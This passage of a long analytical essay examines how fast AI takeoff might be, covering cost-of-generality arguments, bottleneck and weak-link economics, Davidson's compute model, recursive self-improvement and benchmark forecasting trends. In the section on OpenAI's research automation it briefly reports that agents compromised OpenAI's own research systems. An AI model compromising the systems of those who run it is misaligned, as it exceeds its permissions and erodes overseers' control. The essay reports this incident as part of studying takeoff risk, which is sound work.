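Specialised programs can also work together, but somebody has to combine them. A protein laboratory, for instance, needs a person who knows which programs to use, how to prepare the data and which results to distrust. An AI agent that can do this work gives a newcomer abilities that only the laboratory had before. It gives the laboratory much less, because its staff could already run protein-design programs such as RFdiffusion.

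A fair comparison should therefore include people who know how to use the specialised tools. On a set of 100 research problems, for example, a general system might solve 40 alone, experts with specialised programs 60, and the general system with the same programs 65. The general system's advantage over the experts is then 5 problems, plus whatever it saves by not needing the experts. The experts would seem far ahead if the general system were tested only without the programs, and comparing its own two scores would give it credit for what the programs added.

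Tools don't always help. Han and colleagues let eleven models use web search and, in most cases, a program for analysing images and doing calculations. Every model improved, but the best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Across all eleven, tools corrected 708 wrong answers but made 250 right answers wrong, often because a model failed to combine what it had found with the original evidence.

As agents make fewer such mistakes, a general system should rarely do much worse than the best specialised program it can use. It can use Stockfish, which anyone can download, but a drug company can keep its best design program secret and a hospital can keep its records private. Specialised systems are likely to keep their lead longest where their owners don't share them.

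## How the size of the gap affects takeoff speed

A general system that covers far more tasks than specialised ones seems likely to cause a fast takeoff, though this depends on several steps, each of which can fail. The clearest argument linking a large capability gap to a fast takeoff is about cost.

### Paying once for general ability

Barnett asks us to suppose that automating any one task, such as translation or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would start with the most profitable tasks and automate the others slowly, as they could afford them. Now suppose that a company could instead build general intelligence for $999 billion and then adapt it to any task for $1 billion. The first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later task would cost only $1 billion. Barnett concludes that the world would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything,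 in one big lump of the kind Hanson thinks unlikely.

The table shows an economy with 100 tasks that spends $100 billion a year on automation. The lump depends on assuming that a half-finished general system is useless. The last column drops this assumption, so each tenth of the $999 billion buys a model that companies can adapt to ten more tasks.

| Year | Separate system for each task | General system, useless until finished | General system, useful along the way |
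|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 tasks | 0 tasks | 40 tasks |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 11 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Generality cuts the time from 1,000 years to 11 in both of the last two columns, but only the middle column has a jump. So a large saving of time from generality is a good reason to expect automation to be fast, but not to expect it to be sudden.

Language models have so far been more like the last column. Barnett points out that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He thinks the speed of takeoff depends on how much more computing it takes to train a model that can automate almost everything than one that can automate a few valuable tasks. He guessed that the first takes between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much, and expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's test if the lower figure is right.

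The cost of running a model matters too. If an AI accountant costs more per hour than a human one, most firms will keep the human, even if adapting the AI would be cheap. Barnett expects companies to reduce this cost by adapting a general model to a task and then shrinking it.

Another reason some people expect a jump is that a company that has built one AGI can quickly make a million copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces a slightly worse player that people already have. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it doesn't cause one. If AGI appeared today, its copies would replace much weaker programs, and the effect could be enormous. But if it appears after many slightly weaker systems, its copies will mostly replace those.

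### Bottleneck tasks

A large advantage on most tasks can still have a small effect if people have to do the rest. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of some work and does it *s* times as fast as people did. Then the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI does its share 100 times as fast.

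| Share automated | Days of human work left | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and automating the last hundredth doubles it again. The last tasks are bottlenecks that limit the whole process until AI can do them too.

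Making AI faster at the tasks it already does hardly speeds up the whole job. If AI did 90% of the work, raising its speed from 100 times human speed to a million times would raise the overall speed-up only from 9 times to 10. A system's range therefore matters more than its lead on any one task. Suppose specialised programs can do 90% of a job and a general system can do 99%, each at 100 times human speed. The general system can do only nine percentage points more of the job, but it finishes more than five times as fast.

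The formula also shows how smooth progress in ability can produce a sharp rise in output. If the automated share of tasks grows by ten percentage points a year, from 50% to 100%, the speed-up goes from 2 to 9 in the first four years and from 9 to 100 in the fifth, even though the AI improves no faster that year. But the ninefold speed-up before then would give people a great deal of warning. And if the last tenth of the tasks is much harder to automate than the rest, the final rise might take decades.

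One reply to this argument is that the list of tasks isn't fixed, because people can reorganise work around whatever AI lacks. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, argues that today's jobs reflect what made economic sense before AI, and that companies may have strong incentives to make jobs less messy and easier to divide. A builder who spends ten days of every project discussing designs with the customer might offer five standard designs instead, and cut the discussion to two days. If automation cut the other 90 days' work to 0.9 days, the project would then take 2.9 days instead of 10.9.

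Another reply is that investment flows to the bottleneck. When nine tenths of a process costs almost nothing, anyone who can speed up the last tenth can earn a lot of money, so inventors who used to work on the whole process will concentrate there. This should shorten the delay, but money can't remove some bottlenecks, such as the years a drug trial takes.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones used it to study AI, starting from William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while factories have become far more productive, so haircuts are now much more expensive relative to factory goods. They concluded that growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve, rather than on what we already do well.

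The most detailed recent version is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat output as a combination of many tasks and use σ to represent how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ below 1, which means not very easily. If σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, their equation becomes:

output = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

If both *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are 10, output is 5. If *Y*₁ becomes infinite, output rises only to 10. The speed-up formula is the same equation with each task weighted by its share of the work. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so by this reasoning an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

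Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The gain from automating a task comes slowly. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The savings grow because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do at the same tasks. At that rate, the machine's advantage reaches about a third after ten years.

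This argument assumes that machines get better gradually. A firm that suddenly gets an AI that can do $100 worth of work for $1 saves $99 immediately. The historical estimates are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated each year, a method they call heroic.

They then simulated future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when AI automates the last weak links. Growth speeds up in both cases because automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation.

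Projected growth depends heavily on when automation happens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% in 2040, enough to double output in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because they expect automation to happen sooner. Someone can therefore accept the weak-links theory in full and still expect a much faster takeoff than Jones and Tonetti do.

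Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that there is nothing especially "AI" about the model. New ideas in it improve every task, whereas real companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. It also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Finally, it has no digital workers. Growth in the model is held back because the supply of human workers grows slowly, but a company could make as many copies of an AI worker as its computers could run. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

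The objection about digital workers is the strongest, because it concerns generality. Weak links slow growth only while some essential tasks need people. If one AI could do every desk job, desk work would not be a weak link, though physical work might remain one until robots improved.

Weak links also offer less protection against harm. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward, because a company needs every link in a chain to work, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to economic growth and still help someone hack the financial system.

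### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to calculate the length of a takeoff from the size of the gap. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, worth about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using the AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. He leaves out any further delay caused by organisations not making it a priority.

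Davidson measures the gap by the extra computing needed to train the more capable AI. He counts better algorithms as extra computing, since an algorithm that is twice as efficient has the same effect as twice as many computers. The result, which he calls effective compute, is a product of three things:

effective compute = quality of software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that the final AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. With only human researchers, he expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year at first and then more slowly, because companies can't keep increasing the share of the world's chips they use for one model. Growth would average about 3.2-fold a year, reaching 10,000-fold in eight years.

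More detailed versions gave different answers.

| Version of the model | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human researchers only | 8 |
| Full model, human researchers only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI helping in research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied assumptions | 3 |

Help from AI therefore cuts the time by more than half in the full model, even though no single system suddenly becomes far more capable. In the varied runs, a tenth of takeoffs took less than about ten months and another tenth took more than twelve years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it.

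Davidson also found that takeoff is likely to be faster if AGI is easy to build. If AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest model, the gap can't be larger than that. Companies would also be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so they could cross much of the gap by buying more. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has some reason to expect a faster takeoff.

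He expected the step from AGI to AI that is far better than people at nearly everything to take less than another year. Software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he thought AGI would increase research effort on it more than tenfold. If that made progress ten times as fast, the next doubling would take about five weeks.

The model's results depend on quantities that nobody knows well, such as how much progress is lost when many researchers work at once and duplicate one another's efforts. At a setting of 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress about five times as fast, and at 0.1 only about 1.3 times as fast. A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)* found that even with this setting fixed at 0.7, full automation arrived in 2027 under aggressive assumptions and 2040 under Davidson's best guesses. The commenter also doubted that companies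 could increase automation as easily as in the model. Even so, a reviewer of Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, later called the model "still (unfortunately)" the best model of takeoff in the world.

Later estimates of the inputs are higher. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), computing for the largest models had been growing 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms were adding another threefold, for a combined 13.5-fold. At that rate, crossing Davidson's gap would take about three and a half years without any help from AI. But the essay forecasts that growth will slow to about fivefold a year over the next decade as power and other resources run short, which would lengthen the crossing to nearly six years.

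The same essay has a simpler model of takeoff, based on total research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year models of a given ability became ten times as efficient to run and companies had 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do in one year. A year later it does about 25% as much, and a year after that about six times as much. AI can therefore go from contributing very little to doing most of the research in two years, even if its growth rate stays the same.

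However, this calculation assumes that AI can replace human researchers. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, unlimited AI effort could speed it up at most tenfold. That would still fit a century of progress into a decade, which is roughly what the essay predicts, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

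### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement could make takeoff much faster than any of these averages suggest. For that to happen, AI would have to do nearly all of the research, because any remaining human tasks would limit the speed. New discoveries also couldn't become too much harder to make as AI improves.

We can see how much the second condition matters from the research equation that Jones and Tonetti use:

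rate of new ideas = constant × *R*^λ × *Q*^φ

*R* is research effort and *Q* is the stock of ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If the easy discoveries run out, φ is low or even negative.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and *Q* measures how efficient its software is. Doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do, so *R* grows in proportion to *Q*. Each doubling of *Q* then takes less time than the last if λ + φ is above 1, and more time if it is below 1, much as a nuclear chain reaction either grows or dies out. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 years when λ + φ is 1.2 and about 20 years when it is 0.8. These two values are close, and nobody knows the true one for AI research. Coey suggests that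 AI could raise both exponents by choosing better experiments and combining earlier discoveries.

AI could start improving itself before it is fully general. AI research doesn't require driving, calming patients or persuading juries. Most of the work takes place on computers, and an experiment often produces a score within hours. AI Impacts notes that a self-improvement loop could begin well before people recognise AI as human-level in general. A fast takeoff could therefore start from a system that is far from AGI by most definitions, even if general systems have no great advantage outside AI research.

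Christiano doubts that AI will be much better at AI research than at other work. He expects that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion. This would give people outside the laboratories some warning. His view seems reasonable for language models, because their programming skill is useful in AI research and in many other businesses.

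Computing power is one limit on self-improvement. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers without adding computers, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. Training also takes time. Suppose a new model needs three months of research and then three months of training. Even instant research would only halve the time between models, unless the researchers also sped up training.

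Data may be another limit, and Davidson's model leaves it out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that paired designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with collections of text from each of those years. Better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. An AI that could only redesign models would therefore miss the larger source of past gains. But AI can also select text and write practice problems, so this limit may not be severe.

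AI Impacts raises a more general doubt, which is that feedback loops are common but very few become fast enough and last long enough to dominate everything else. Savings accounts earn compound interest, for example, but hardly anyone becomes a billionaire that way. We need evidence about how strong the feedback loop in AI research is before we expect it to be an exception.

### How much research AI does at OpenAI

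Some of the best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reported in September that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time. OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

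These agents are much better at some parts of research than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises new estimates that OpenAI published in November.

| Work handed to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, March | 23% |
| The same, October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, March | 13% |
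| The same, October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October | 25% |

The rates rose quickly, though OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Uneven progress like the difference between the last two rows creates bottlenecks. If a project needs both kinds of work, people will spend more and more of their time on the second kind. OpenAI expects this too, and adds that computing supply may become a more important limit as other limits disappear. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

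The ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to one human workday therefore doesn't mean that research is four times as fast. When OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents, their answers suggested a smaller gain. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the whole team without agents, the agents are worth about two thirds more staff (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). The speed-up formula gives about the same result if AI has automated about 40% of the work and does it 100 times as fast. The answers are only guesses about an imaginary choice, but if they are roughly right, most of the possible speed-up is still to come and depends on tasks that agents do badly.

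Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised its own research systems. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that recursive self-improvement must not happen without human oversight. But slowing one project may do little to slow research as a whole. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing used for them fell by 59% in a week, and researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models.

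If AI were already speeding up its own development a great deal, we would expect models to be improving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's models' error in predicting text, measured before the later stages of training, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years.

AI research agents could be part of the reason for the faster progress, but there are other explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its agents were too weak to be the cause, and that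 Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both speed-ups could come from reinforcement learning for reasoning, a training method that Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier speed-up to reasoning models and this kind of training. So faster progress isn't yet good evidence of a self-sustaining loop, although OpenAI's own figures show that AI is helping.

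### Combining the gap with the manner of arrival

The size of the gap and the way AGI arrives can vary independently. For each prediction, the last column of the table gives a condition that could make it wrong.

| Capability gap | Arrival of AGI | Takeoff it suggests | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Sudden | Fast, with little warning, as Yudkowsky expects | Slower if people still have to do a few essential tasks |
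| Large | Gradual | Several years of visible acceleration, probably steepest near the end, as in Davidson's model | Much faster if AI can do all of AI research early on |
| Small | Sudden | A surprise for researchers but a small change for everyone else, because specialised systems already do most of the work | Faster if the few tasks that only AGI can do are the last bottlenecks |
| Small | Gradual | Slow, with gains spread over many developers | Fast if specialised systems together automate AI research, as Drexler thinks possible |

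## How predictable AI development has been

The four views of takeoff imply different answers about how well people can forecast AI, and so how much warning they would get. If Yudkowsky is right about a threshold, trends will hold for years, but forecasts based on them will fail near the threshold. If Hanson is right that AI needs thousands of small innovations, people should see AGI coming decades ahead. If AI is a general-purpose technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, adoption should be easier to forecast than invention, because organisations change slowly whatever the laboratories discover. Christiano expects trends to hold but get steeper, so a forecaster who draws a straight line will underestimate progress but should notice the error in time to correct it.

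Some aspects of AI development are also easier to forecast than others. In 2024, it was easier to predict the average score of the best models of 2026 across many tests than whether those models would solve one particular kind of maths problem, because surprisingly good results on some tests tend to cancel out surprisingly bad ones on others. The number of accountants who would still have jobs was also harder to predict than the average score, because it depends on employers and laws as well as on AI.

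### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives a probability of 50% to each word that actually comes next, its loss is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of that probability). If it gives 90%, its loss is 0.11.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues found that loss falls along a simple curve as developers use more computing:

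loss = constant × *C*^−0.05

*C* is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%, whether the developer starts with a small model or a large one. The pattern held as computing grew more than a millionfold.

The exact curve depended on how people trained models at the time. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that training text should grow as fast as model size. Using about the same amount of computing, their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher because it was trained on more than four times as much text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the earlier imbalance as an exception, since developers had otherwise kept such settings close to the best available.

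Scaling laws gave developers a new way to forecast a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But loss is a much less reliable guide to what a model can do, which is what customers care about.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small models failed almost completely but larger ones could do. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got about 80%. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

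Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task 0.1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 11% when it gets each step right 80% of the time, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Scoring only complete answers would show almost no progress and then a leap, even though counting correct steps would show steady improvement.

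The leap is still real for a customer who can't use an answer that is only 90% correct. But people can forecast it by tracking the right underlying measure, as they could have forecast the first intercontinental missile from the speed of shorter-range rockets.

Later research suggests that such predictions work for modest increases in computing. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen predicted how models would perform with ten times as much computing. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average of a large set of tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. They could do this for models with up to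 four times as much computing, or about a year of growth at recent rates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. On an invented test with *D* = 156 and *a* = 0.35, models at 150, 156 and 162 on the index score 11%, 50% and 89% respectively.

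Something like this happened on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%. The two models are only 12.5 points apart on the index. A gain of that size takes about eleven months at the usual rate, and this one took six and a half.

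Once a test has many results, the index predicts scores on it fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on tests with more than 40 scores. It is harder to estimate a test's difficulty before any model does well on it. While every model scores close to zero, a test that models will pass next year looks the same as one they will fail for another decade. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

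Predicting when AI will be able to run a company or design a weapon is therefore harder than predicting next year's average score. The average may rise as predicted even if no one knows when a particular ability will arrive.

### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The rate for models that don't reason was 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models had set records by June 2026, and their scores all fall within about two points of a straight line.

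The next records were further above the line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by about the start of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* reported two days later that it had scored 174. The table compares that score with three forecasts for the same day.

| Basis of the forecast | Expected score | Points above forecast | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
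| GPT-6 Astra's 169, plus two months at 14 points a year | 171.3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| The line through the thirteen earlier records | 168 | 6 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues' forecast from late 2025 | 166 | 8 | 7 |

The forecast in the bottom row is the fairest test, because Ho and colleagues made it a year in advance. They expected a gain of 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the index. Progress was faster than they expected, but only about seven months ahead of their forecast.

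AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. At 14 points a year, Fable 5.2 would have had to beat the trend by 140 points, which would have required a score of about 308. It beat the trend by about a twentieth of those 140 points.

This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. The highest score has risen by only 48 points since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would be nearly three times as large as the whole rise since then. Even an overnight jump equal to two years of progress, or 28 points, could fairly be called sudden, because it would be about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 Codex, released 21 months later.

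A departure of a few points could also be partly measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% range for a leading model usually extends about three points either way, and Epoch AI notes that old scores can shift when new data come in. In one version of its figures, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, and in a later version it was slightly behind. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds that one result should barely change anyone's estimate of a trend. A company may have increased computing by an unusually large amount for one model, which brings forward gains that it can't repeat the next time.

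### A change of speed in 2024

Reasoning models produced the biggest surprise on the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130 points. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 133 by December, but OpenAI's o1 scored 143 that month. That put o1 about a year and a half ahead of the old trend, well short of ten years.

The change in the rate of progress mattered more than the jump. A forecast that kept extending the old trend would have predicted about 144 points for November 2026, 30 points below the actual record. By then the forecast was five years behind, though no single model accounted for most of the error.

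Epoch AI estimates that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in the time horizon, which is measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each one to early results and seeing how well it predicted later ones. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Progress sped up on those three measures but not on the fourth, which was based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

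This supports Christiano's view, since the trend got steeper without an enormous jump. But nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed. The test shows that the new trend was easy to follow once it had begun, but not that anyone could have predicted when it would begin.

Outsiders may also learn about the next change late. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent assessment. That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic's staff could therefore see a takeoff begin before anyone else could check it.

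### Ability has no natural unit

A straight line on the index doesn't show that AI is improving by equal amounts. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the problem to measuring human intelligence. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test has done better than someone who scores 4, but that doesn't make them 50% better at maths. The size of the steps on the index depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose, and other curves fit the scores about as well.

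Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, a time horizon of one hour would grow to about 7 hours after one year, 48 after two and 338 after three. The index would rise by the same amount each year, while the time horizon would rise by about 6 hours, then 41, then 290. If equal steps in time horizon were equal steps in ability, the essay argues, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5.

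Changes in the tests can also create a trend. Designers write new tests to distinguish between current models, and change them as the models improve. If they began writing different kinds of tests in 2024, that could have made both the index and the time horizon rise faster. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence of faster AI progress than it seems.

Measuring a jump in months avoids part of the problem. If a model reaches a score in June that the old trend would have reached in December, it is six months early on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. This works well for scores that some later model has reached, but for a new record, the number of months still depends on how the forecaster extends the trend.

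The most important effects of AI might depend on a threshold that the index doesn't mark. Suppose AI research becomes self-sustaining at a score of 200. The step from 199 to 201 would look like any other two-point gain, just as layer 57 of Fermi's pile was no thicker than layer 56. A smooth index is therefore good evidence against a jump in test scores, but much weaker evidence against a jump in what AI can do.

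### Loss as a forecast

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed going back to loss as a common measure of progress. The article gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of data from its code. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. Pachocki expects more abilities of that importance when loss falls to about 0.7.

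Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss. This supports the view that researchers can forecast a model's average loss without knowing which abilities will come with it. Pachocki's forecast about 0.7 also doesn't name a particular ability, so it will be hard to tell whether it was right.

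Loss also failed to reflect most of the progress made over three years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan points out that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

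Then, in 2026, the loss itself stopped following its trend. Cotra and Denain found that it began falling about seven times faster, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the dataset is small.

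The index shows no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model with much better pretraining might gain less from long reasoning, so its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, so forecasters still can't tell from the two measures whether 2026 was an ordinary year.

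### Forecasts from computing power

Computing power was once the most convenient basis for long forecasts, because people can count chips and estimate budgets years ahead. Davidson's model of takeoff is based on it. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to AI's progress in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power the models took to train.

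A forecast based on computing therefore needs a good estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. An older estimate, from data up to 2023, was that the computing needed to reach a given ability fell threefold each year. Ho and colleagues later put the yearly fall at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows how long better algorithms alone would take to cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap if the amount of computing used did not grow.

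| Improvement in algorithms each year | Years to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 |

The higher figures probably overstate the relevant rate, because they measure how quickly developers can match an ability that someone else has already reached. That is often easier than reaching it first, especially if they can learn from the leader's outputs. But even the difference between threefold and sixfold changes the answer by more than three years.

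Computing could still matter a great deal indirectly, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on the assumption that investment in computing also drives progress in algorithms. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow the growth of computing and progress in algorithms. But the model assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a takeoff is.

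### The Olympiad forecasts

In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the usual time limits. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky had said more than 16%, and Christiano agreed to treat this as 16%.

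Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market about the forecast, quotes the rule for choosing that problem. It was problem 6 unless that problem was geometry, or unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In either case, problem 3 was used instead.

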